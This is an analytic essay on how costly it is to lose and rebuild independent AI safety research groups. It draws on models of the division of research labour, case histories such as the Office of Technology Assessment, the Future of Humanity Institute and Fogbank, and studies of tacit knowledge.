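A threshold makes some losses worse than the last, but not all. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives a formula for research that progresses slowly until enough people join, then speeds up and levels off. If 100 researchers are enough to realise a method's full promise, n researchers realise a share of 3x² − 2x³, where x = n/100.

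Losing the first ten researchers removes only 2.8% of the original total, while going from 60 to 50 removes 14.8%. Once fewer than half remain, each further loss removes less. Losing the last ten again removes only 2.8%, because they had too few colleagues to achieve much.

Critical mass supports the argument for a premium only when a field is near the threshold, because a field well above it loses little when one group closes and a field well below it gains little when one survives. In a field well below the threshold, a premium that keeps a few people in their jobs may be poor value unless the funder is prepared to pay for enough people to cross it. Those few might still be worth keeping as the core of a later recovery, a possibility that Kitcher's formula leaves out.

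### How many approaches researchers should pursue

Kitcher mainly wanted to know how a scientific community should divide its people between rival methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agreed that X-rays were more promising. Each chemist sensibly chose X-rays, so nobody tried building models, the method that would have worked.

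In the simpler version, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. There is no critical mass, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. The formula has the same shape as the chance that independent groups catch a flaw, so each worker lost lowers the chance of success by more than the one before.

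Suppose there are ten researchers, k is 0.5, and p is 0.5 for one method and 0.3 for the other. Kitcher assumes that both methods can't succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. If all ten researchers use the better method, the community's chance is about 50%. If six use the better method and four use the other, it is 73%. The four would each be using what they regard as the worse method, but the community would be much more likely to get an answer.

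The result can reverse if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Kitcher found that if there are no more workers than one method needs to realise its full promise, all of them should work on the better method. This is probably the best theoretical argument in this literature for concentrating safety researchers at the labs. If good researchers are very scarce and safety work needs large teams, dividing them could leave every team too small. If a small team can make useful progress, the argument favours dividing them.

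Ambition can sometimes lead researchers to divide themselves well among methods. In Kitcher's model, everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, so a crowded method becomes less attractive and some researchers switch. When a method needs a critical mass, though, one person switching to it may achieve nothing, and everyone can get stuck on the popular choice. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move a whole team at once. The prize mechanism probably wouldn't protect independent AI safety groups, because a researcher's chance of winning a prize shrinks as more colleagues join, but a lab salary doesn't.

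Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, also found that a mix of two types of researchers was best in many simulated research areas. Researchers who avoided common approaches made those who followed others more productive.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communication instead of prizes. His simulations, published in 2007 and 2010, can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. One drug works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, but the doctors don't know which is better. In each round, every doctor gives their preferred drug to 1,000 patients and sees the results, along with those of certain colleagues. The doctors then update their beliefs and choose again.

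Zollman compared a network in which every doctor saw everyone's results with a ring in which each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected doctors agreed sooner but were more often wrong. An unlucky run with the better drug could persuade all of them to abandon it, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. In the ring, misleading results spread slowly enough for someone to keep trying the better drug.

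The group benefited from a period of disagreement that eventually ended, which Zollman called transient diversity. Either stubborn doctors or poor communication could produce it. When he combined the two, the disagreement could last so long that the group failed to settle on an answer.

Zollman illustrated the danger with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, and according to the usual story this persuaded doctors to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was right, and two of the scientists who revived it won a Nobel Prize. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. They suspect that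 real examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

The simulation result is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many more settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. In a community of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected network did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, while the connected network took 20.

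Less communication helped only when the community was small, each round produced little data and the two options were nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought there were better remedies, such as having some researchers continue to explore the less popular option. They still found that the need for transient diversity held up across the models they discussed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many ways of improving group decisions work by preserving a variety of solutions for longer.

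AI safety might meet the narrow conditions. It has fairly few researchers, and it is often hard to tell which approach is working. But fast progress makes a slow route to the truth less attractive, and Zollman's model isn't about the number of institutions. When a lab absorbs a group, the group's researchers may talk more to their new colleagues and less to everyone else, so the model doesn't clearly predict the effect of losing an independent institution.

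It seems sensible to keep testing approaches that most researchers have given up on. A lab could do this by funding rival teams, but one management decision could end all their projects, whereas separate institutions would each have to make the same mistake.

### Rebuilding in a hurry

Rebuilding can also have convex costs because hiring quickly is expensive. Economists often assume that the cost of expanding an organisation rises with the square of how fast it grows. Suppose that hiring h researchers in one year costs h² units on top of their salaries, because of higher offers, overworked managers and bad hires. Hiring 30 people in one year then costs 900 units, while hiring ten a year for three years costs 300.

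Replacing two groups of 30 in the same year would cost 3,600, four times as much as replacing one, because both would compete for the same people. This penalty depends on how many groups the field must replace at once and how quickly, not on how many survive. If a field lost ten groups over 20 years and replaced each one slowly, the penalty would be small.

A funder who worries mainly about this problem could start rebuilding before the need is certain, rather than keep every group open. Whether that would be early enough depends on how long rebuilding takes.

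### What would reveal the shape of the curve

Nobody seems to have measured how the cost of losing AI safety groups changes as more of them disappear. The 40% and 20% figures above are invented, and so is the critical mass of 100 researchers.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) comes closest to measuring this effect. It maps collaborations among the researchers behind 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics (which deals more with present harms such as bias), then removes the best-connected researchers 100 at a time. The share of collaborations between people in the same field rose from 83.1% to 85.8%, 89.7%, 90.5% and finally 90.7%. Removing the second hundred raised the share more than removing the first, but the later increases were much smaller. If each loss simply did more harm than the last, the increases should have kept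 growing.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and that removing 200 people from the network cut this share to 50.8%. They called these links extremely fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share fell by about as much, from 86.4% to 47.5%. The drop may just be the usual effect of removing the best-connected people from a network. The study also measures the separation between two fields, not the harm from losing institutions, and it excludes preprints, where nonprofits publish much of their work.

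Researchers could test the independent-checks claim directly by giving five groups the same AI model with hidden flaws planted in it and recording which flaws each group found. Five groups contain ten possible pairs and ten possible trios, so one trial could show how the chance that every group misses a flaw changes with the number of groups. The share of flaws that all five missed would put an upper limit on b for that set of flaws. Including a lab's own team would show how much the outsiders added. But the people planting the flaws can only plant kinds they have thought of, so the trial would probably underestimate the common blind spot.

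Overlap between real findings would also help estimate the total number of flaws. If one group finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and ten are the same, the second group has found half of the first group's flaws. If the groups work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, this suggests about 30 flaws in total, of which the two groups have found 25. Shared blind spots would make this estimate too low.

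Researchers could look for evidence of a critical mass in how the remaining groups fare after one closes. If those groups take longer to fill jobs, if editors can't find reviewers without conflicts of interest, or if output per researcher falls, the field is probably close to a threshold. If the remaining groups hire the displaced staff and carry on as before, it probably isn't. Comparing a subject that lost one of its six groups with one that lost one of its two would be especially useful.

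The drawbacks of growing quickly may be the easiest to study, because funders are already paying for it. Coefficient Giving could take grantees that doubled their staff in a year and those that grew by a fifth, and compare how much they spent per new researcher and how many of those researchers were still there two years later.

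## How long it takes to rebuild a research institution

How much harm a slow rebuild does depends on how much warning funders get and how long the need lasts. Suppose a replacement takes T years to become useful, the funder learns of the need w years before it begins, and the need lasts D years. Suppose also that the finished replacement is worth a share q of what the old group would have been worth. If T is between w and w + D, the replacement delivers

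q × (1 − (T − w) / D)

of what the old group would have delivered had someone kept it alive. This share is the rebuild fraction. If rebuilding takes three years, the warning comes one year ahead, the need lasts four years and the replacement is 80% as good, the rebuild fraction is 0.4. Without any warning it is 0.2. A half-built group could do some useful work before it was finished, so the formula is a little pessimistic.

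T depends on which parts of the institution have gone, because some take weeks to replace and others take years.

### What has to be rebuilt, and in what order

A new institution can now get funding quickly. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, within six weeks of their first conversation, according to Resolution's grant announcement. It approved a first grant of $10 million for another new institute 12 days after the first conversation about the institute. Coefficient Giving sped up partly by requiring fewer sign-offs, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A group that Coefficient Giving turned down would probably wait much longer for money.

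A nonprofit can usually set up a legal entity and find premises within months, but a university institute has to work through its host. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) needed 308 emails to get one small grant paid into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Security is a newer requirement. Resolution warned in its launch announcement that labs may be unwilling to share their newest models with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security.

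A senior team is harder to get than money or an office, because few people have led this kind of research and most of them already have jobs. Resolution said a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was making it hard to spend the money now available, and admitted that its own recruiting might make the shortage worse.

Junior researchers take years to train, and training can't start until there are senior people to supervise them. FHI often found applicants too focused on narrow topics, so in 2018 it started a programme to teach young researchers its broader way of working. The programme gave them two years, which is less time than a doctorate takes.

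A research institution needs a track record to earn a reputation and the trust of others. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, pointed out that a business school known for its teaching can't buy a reputation for research. A lab that lets outsiders test an unreleased model needs to believe that they will keep its secrets. An official who acts on a group's warning wants to know whether its previous warnings were sound, and a new group has none.

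Several of these steps have to happen in sequence, so the slow ones account for most of the total time. Suppose money and paperwork take three months, hiring a senior team takes another six, the first serious results take 18 months after that, and a lab or government takes a further year to start relying on the group. The total is 39 months, and a funder who halves the time for money and paperwork saves only six weeks of it. These figures are invented, but the order of the steps is realistic, so a very fast grant may do little to speed up the rebuild.

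### Why doubling the budget doesn't halve the time

Dierickx and Cool asked why a firm with a valuable resource can stay ahead of rivals who have plenty of money. They compared a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub, with research spending as the flow from the tap and know-how going out of date as a leak. A manager can increase spending immediately, but know-how takes time to build up.

Dierickx and Cool called one obstacle to building know-how quickly "time compression diseconomies". Spending at a given rate builds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half as long. Students may learn less in a one-year MBA than in a two-year one, even with twice the teaching and twice the books. Crash research programmes are typically less effective than programmes that spend the same money over a longer period. They also tell of a British lord who explains to an American that a lawn like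 his takes good soil, seed and watering, which are easy to provide, and five centuries of upkeep.

Suppose the know-how a group gains each year equals the square root of what it spends that year. If it spends 4 units a year for four years, it gains 2 a year and ends with 8, at a total cost of 16. If it spends the same 16 over two years, at 8 a year, it ends with only about 5.7. To reach 8 in two years, it must spend 16 a year, or 32 in total, so halving the time doubles the cost. As in the earlier hiring example, the yearly cost rises with the square of the pace. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a later formal model, also derives the higher cost of speed from diminishing returns to effort.

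The extra cost of rebuilding in a hurry isn't always a reason to keep the old group. Suppose upkeep costs 4 units a year, closing the group and rebuilding it in a hurry costs 32, and the need arises in ten years. Keeping the group would then cost 40. If the need might never arise, closing the group and rebuilding only if necessary looks cheaper still. The argument for preservation is stronger when the delay itself causes harm, or when no amount of spending would shorten it, as when the new group needs a two-year record of honest dealing with a lab.

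Dierickx and Cool listed other obstacles to catching up. A firm that already knows a lot often finds it easier to learn more. Building one resource can also depend on having another. This could trap a new testing group, which needs access to unreleased models to build its skills and a record of skilful testing to get that access.

Know-how also decays, which helps newcomers. If most technical knowledge about AI models goes out of date within a couple of years, an old group's head start is worth less than its age suggests. Dierickx and Cool thought a lead would be extremely hard to sustain where know-how decays fast and is expensive to rebuild quickly, because everyone has to keep rebuilding it. A group's reputation for honesty probably lasts longer than its technical knowledge, so reputation may be the better reason to preserve an old group.

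They warned that many resources don't have these properties. Their evidence that haste has diminishing returns came from studies of industrial research in the 1960s. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI safety groups.

### How German science departments recovered from losing people and buildings

The best evidence on recovery comes from Nazi Germany. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected science departments.

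Good departments attract good scientists, who attract money for good laboratories, so it's hard to tell from ordinary comparisons between departments which of these produces the research. Waldinger needed losses of scientists and buildings that were unrelated to a department's prospects. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university scientists, and it extended the law to Austria in 1938. Later, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings and left others untouched.

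For the 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger recorded all the scientists in German and Austrian physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, along with their papers in leading journals and the citations to those papers. The government dismissed 15.0% of the physicists, 14.1% of the chemists and 18.7% of the mathematicians. The dismissed scientists included 11 past or future Nobel laureates, and the physicists among them had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933. Losses varied widely even within one university. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists.

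In simplified form, the estimate was

output = department effect + year effect + a(year) × share dismissed + b(year) × share bombed + error

The department effect removes lasting differences, such as Göttingen always having been stronger than a small provincial university. The year effect removes anything that affected every department equally, such as the war. With both removed, Waldinger could test whether the departments that suffered heavier losses fell further behind than the others. He let a and b vary by date to see whether the damage faded.

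| | Dismissal of scientists | Bombing of facilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-run fall in output from a 10% loss | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | Still behind in 1980 | Recovered by 1961 |
| Papers in leading journals lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

The short-run effects in the table come from the 2016 version, which also confirms that only the loss of scientists did lasting damage. The recovery dates and the totals of lost papers come from the draft. A standard deviation measures how widely output varies. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would take it to the 48th.

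Losing a leading scientist was much worse. In the draft, Waldinger estimates that losing someone in the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. The reduction in department size explained only part of the lasting decline. He identified weaker hiring as the main cause, especially after a department had lost its best people. The published version describes star scientists as key to attracting other successful ones, so a department that hired weaker scientists in 1940 had less to offer a strong candidate in 1950.

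An AI safety group could decline in the same way. If the founder leaves a team of ten, the team loses 10% of its staff, and the other nine may have joined because of the founder. A replacement group would also have trouble getting started, because the strongest candidates would want to know who else was joining.

The study is weaker evidence on how long damage to AI safety institutions would last. German professors often held their posts for decades, so one poor appointment could block a better one for a generation, whereas AI safety nonprofits can change most of their staff in a few years. German departments in 1950 also could not match the salaries at Berkeley. The study compares damaged departments with undamaged ones, so if scientists who would have gone to a damaged department went to an undamaged one instead, the gap overstates the loss to German science. Most of the dismissed scientists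 emigrated, and most of those found university posts abroad, so science as a whole lost less than their old departments did. A safety researcher who moves to a frontier lab may likewise keep doing useful work there.

Waldinger also cautioned, in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), that science has come to rely much more on expensive equipment, so it isn't clear how far his results apply to current policy. This is especially relevant to AI research, which needs enormous computing power. Losing equipment might now lower output by much more than 0.05 standard deviations. But a group that lost only its chips would still have its people, and could buy new chips if a donor paid.

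### Two institutions that closed

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it technical advice that didn't come from the president's agencies. Over more than two decades, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. It had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million when Congress cut off its funding in 1995, according to *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, an article from the American Institute of Physics. Critics had complained that its reports were slow and sometimes biased. Their central argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), was that OTA duplicated work that other bodies could do if Congress asked them.

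The other bodies were slow to take over. An early attempt to move the work to the Congressional Research Service failed when the Librarian of Congress rejected it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, began a technology assessment pilot in 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had produced 16 assessments by 2019, about one a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* counts 157 GAO science and technology reports over 16 years, but that is a broader category. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, nearly OTA's old size.

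Most of that 24-year delay came from a lack of political support. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, and it could easily have afforded $22 million a year. The House voted $6 million to restart OTA in 2019, but the final budget left it out. OTA's history is therefore poor evidence of how long rebuilding takes when a funder wants it done quickly, and better evidence that a funder may not want it done at all. Anyone who closes a group assuming it can always be brought back is relying on a future funder to agree.

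The GAO team had staff, money and a respected parent organisation, but the Foundation for American Innovation said it still had to build a reputation among scientists and trusted relationships with congressional offices. It also had to explain to Congress what it did. A statement at a House Science Committee hearing in the 2019–2021 Congress described GAO as "still far from filling the gap". AIP quoted a judgement that GAO's structure and culture somewhat limited its ability to replicate OTA. A replacement built inside an existing body has an office and a payroll from the start, but it also has to work within that body's habits. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) added that any new programme would lack OTA's network of experts and institutional norms, and would face a more polarised Congress than OTA did.

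The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, and it became an early academic centre for research on the risks of advanced AI. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It took about 14 years to grow to about 40 staff, a size it reached shortly before the pandemic. Its closure had more to do with its host than with money. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising, and the lead researchers and most promising juniors gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

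FHI won a £13.3 million grant in 2018, but a large part of it remained unspent because the faculty first lacked the capacity to handle the hiring and then stopped it. More money would not have helped, but moving the staff to a new legal entity might have. FHI's AI governance programme, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Moving an institution's people out before it closes may cost less than rebuilding it afterwards.

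Sandberg, who worked at FHI for almost all of its existence, acknowledges that his history isn't unbiased. He accepts some of the blame, writing that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university. He quotes a colleague who thought there was no template for building another FHI, since everything depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Copying the organisation chart would not reproduce the results. Dierickx and Cool called this problem causal ambiguity. If even the people inside a successful organisation can't say exactly what made it work, outsiders will struggle to copy it.

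Choosing people also took time. FHI hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. At that rate, an institute that wanted to keep 12 researchers would have to hire about 40. It could hire them all at once if it had the money and enough senior staff to judge their work, but it would still need at least two years to find out whom to keep.

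Closure also had some benefits. Former staff have started new nonprofits, and Sandberg himself warns that organisations can outlive their purpose and tie up resources that something new could use better. But many of the successors have different goals from FHI's, so a funder who needed FHI's kind of work in 2026 could not count on one of them to do it.

### The fast starts of 2026

The research organisation Resolution seems to be a counterexample. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had joined to form a new organisation called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution.

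Most of the slow work had already happened elsewhere. Irving had been the government institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post to work on alignment. The alignment team had already run a £30 million research programme, and the two groups had worked together before they merged. Resolution's launch announcement cited its leaders' scientific reputation as a reason to expect that it could recruit. Resolution therefore shows how fast experienced people can move into a new organisation when a funder already knows them, but not how long it would take to produce such people.

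Resolution took several researchers from the British government's team and much of Timaeus's leadership. The field may still be better off, since the founders expect to get more done together, but counting Resolution as a whole new institution would overstate the gain. If two groups close and their best people form a third, the field has rebuilt at most one of the two it lost.

Even so, Resolution aims to take two years from its launch to reach 40 to 80 full-time staff, and $52 million of its grant depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Two years would be extremely fast by FHI's standards. But Resolution thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, so on its own view two years could be much of the time left before then.

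The organisation has skipped one slow step by not taking on people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. This makes sense for an organisation in a hurry, but if every new group did the same, the field would run out of experienced people to hire.

AI might shorten this step by reducing the need for junior researchers, much as Canon, in Dierickx and Cool's example, overcame Xerox's large network of repair staff by designing copiers that needed less repair. Resolution plans to use AI agents heavily and notes that they have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, though they still lack the judgement of the best human researchers. If agents could do most of what junior researchers do, a small senior team could rebuild a group's output without training anyone. That would weaken the case for preserving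 large teams but strengthen the case for preserving the senior people, whom nobody could replace quickly.

The institute that got its first grant in 12 days is an even weaker test. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, identifies it as the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. Universities have already trained these professors and will presumably want them back. Tsimerman also took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, so a funder looking for an independent replacement would have to ask how independent this institute is.

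Coefficient Giving is spending quickly, but it argues that organisations still need calendar time to expand, hire and make plans, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. This view is convenient for such a funder, but it agrees with Dierickx and Cool and with Resolution's own two-year plan.

The funder has also begun to look for founders directly. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and plans pitch days with other groups. The bounty suggests that the funder can't get good institutions just by offering to fund them.

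### How long a replacement might take

The time needed to rebuild an AI safety institution seems to depend mainly on how many experienced people are still available. If a whole team is ready to move, as with Resolution, the new organisation might be useful within six months. A funder who had to recruit experienced people one at a time, from groups that didn't want to lose them, might need two or three years. Starting with newcomers could take six years or more, since they need training before they can earn anyone's trust. These are rough guesses, and FHI and OTA are too different from each other to narrow them much.

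With six months' warning, a need that lasts four years and a replacement 80% as good as the original, the rebuild fraction is 0.8 if the team is ready to move. It falls to 0.4 if rebuilding takes two and a half years, and to zero if it takes six years, because the need has passed before the replacement is ready.

Losing one research group is much easier to reverse than losing several at once. If one closes, its staff can look for jobs in similar groups, and a funder can find them again. If many close at the same time, more of the staff will leave the field.

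Staff who join a frontier lab are somewhere in between. They keep up with the technology, often more closely than they could outside, and some of them come back, as Irving and METR's founder did. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people now at the labs could do more good by starting their own projects. Absorption would be fairly easy to reverse if enough of them were willing to leave when needed. But even Resolution can't match the labs' equity, and a lab would probably try hardest to keep its safety staff during an emergency.

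## What knowledge disappears when a group breaks up

Those estimates assumed that a replacement would be 80% as good as the original group. That figure may be too high if the original group knew a lot that nobody had written down.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams gain through practice and haven't fully put into words. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain it well enough for someone to learn from the explanation. Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with first applying the idea to scientists. In AI safety, an experienced tester might look at a model's failed attempts at a task and see that it had misread the instructions rather than lacked the ability. She could write down some rules for telling the difference, but a newcomer who followed them would probably still make mistakes for a while.

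### Where a group keeps what it knows

When a group breaks up, its members take their individual knowledge with them. Other knowledge belongs to the team, such as whose doubts to take seriously and who can find the bug in a colleague's code. The rest is in the institution's contacts, records and habits of review. For instance, a lab may have agreed to share unreleased models with a particular nonprofit, and that agreement wouldn't carry over to a researcher's next job.

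The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge since the 1970s, argues that one important kind belongs to a community rather than to any one person. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, gives the example of craft knowledge that laboratories sometimes can't pass on without exchanging staff.

| Holder | What it holds | If the staff scatter | If a lab hires the whole team |
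| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Technical skill, judgement, friendships | Survives while the person keeps practising | Survives, but the lab decides how to use it |
| Team | Who is good at what, how members check one another | Mostly disappears | Survives if the lab keeps the team together |
| Institution | Access agreements, records, habits of review | Agreements lapse, habits fade, and records survive only if somebody keeps them | Other labs may withdraw access, and the new employer's review rules apply |

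Nobody seems to have followed the staff of a closed AI safety group to find out what they could still do, so the table is inferred from evidence in other fields, where researchers have studied the problem for 50 years.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it officially secret until announcing it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

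Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

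The people giving advice often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely. A British group tried this and found it impossible, and Collins estimated that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly into shape, and an American laboratory's laser worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

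Other details looked trivial but mattered. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode.

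Secrecy explains some of these failures. The early articles mainly established who had been first, and a scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that what people published was never enough for others to repeat the work. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still phoned its authors first to check the measurements. Collins also warned that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. Much of AI safety research is new and experimental too, but its apparatus is mostly software, which people can copy exactly.

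### Whether the world could forget how to design a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, considered a much larger loss, that of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons. They argued that designers rely on judgement acquired through practice as well as on physics. If design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that judgement might die out. A country could still build a bomb afterwards, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. Their argument challenges the usual view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because so much of the relevant physics is public.

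The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and on the history of the first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

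The Soviet Union came close to testing whether a written description was enough. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier an account of the American bomb that included a detailed diagram. Soviet designers tried to copy the bomb, but MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that their work was closer to reinvention, as was that of the British programme, which had also started from an American design.

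Reinvention evidently works, though. By 1995 five countries besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions, despite efforts to stop staff moving between programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that newcomers can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is and can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power or other military technology, and that a simpler route to a crude weapon might exist. A new AI safety group would have similar advantages, because it would know that outsiders can test frontier models usefully and could hire people from computer security or academic machine learning.

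### The warhead material that came out too pure

The US government has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old production facilities. The agency considered a substitute that was easier to make but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

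In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. The new Fogbank factory opened about a year late, which GAO noted was almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay. The NNSA had also stopped funding work at the pilot plant in 2003, though it later funded some more. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but conceded that losing experienced staff had complicated the restart. Both accounts could be partly right if the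 agency still had the recipe but the recipe left out something important.

According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, and the new plant made purer Fogbank than the old one. But they seem not to have known that the warhead design depended on an impurity that the new process removed, and the agency had to change the process to put it back.

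The original makers don't seem to have recorded that the impurity mattered, and they may never have known. If they didn't know, interviewing them before they retired would not have helped. The old material had worked because people kept making it the same way. A safety group could also depend on a habit that nobody has thought to explain. For example, its results may be reliable because one colleague insists on rerunning everyone's experiments, which the group's published methods don't mention.

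### Skills fade even while the doors stay open

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) measured how quickly Lockheed lost experience in building its L-1011 TriStar airliner. Workers usually need fewer hours to build each plane as they build more of them, but at Lockheed the hours rose again after production slowed. Benkard estimated that the company's stock of experience shrank by about 39% a year unless new production replenished it. Experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

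A company that loses 39% of its experience can lose a much smaller share of its output. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per plane by 20%, the company would need about 17% more labour per plane after the loss. That is costly, but far less so than starting again.

Lockheed was still building planes throughout this period. Paying a safety group's salaries may therefore preserve less than a funder expects if the group has no current models to work on. The premium would have to cover practice as well as salaries. The $24 million for the idle warhead plant shows that keeping people ready can cost a lot even when they produce nothing. But aircraft assembly is very different from research, and nobody knows whether safety researchers would forget faster or slower than Lockheed did.

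### What an independent safety group might lose

Some safety tests are useful only if the company hasn't tuned its model to pass them. Designing one takes skill, which belongs mostly to individuals, and a stock of unpublished test questions, which belongs to the institution. Writing everything down and sharing it, the usual way to preserve tacit knowledge, works badly here because a company could train its model on any test it had seen. If a company hires the people who wrote a hidden test, their knowledge survives and might make its model safer, but outsiders could no longer trust a good score on that test.

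Groups such as METR also depend on their relationships with labs for access to unreleased models. It is unclear how much these relationships rest on personal trust, but the laser study suggests it could be a lot. Of the twelve transfers of laser knowledge that Collins mapped, only one began with a letter from a stranger, and that link was fragile at first. The others grew out of earlier exchanges, official ties or acquaintance. One began because a researcher had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. Such friendships would survive a group's closure, but a lab's legal and security staff would probably want to vet the researcher's new employer before sharing anything.

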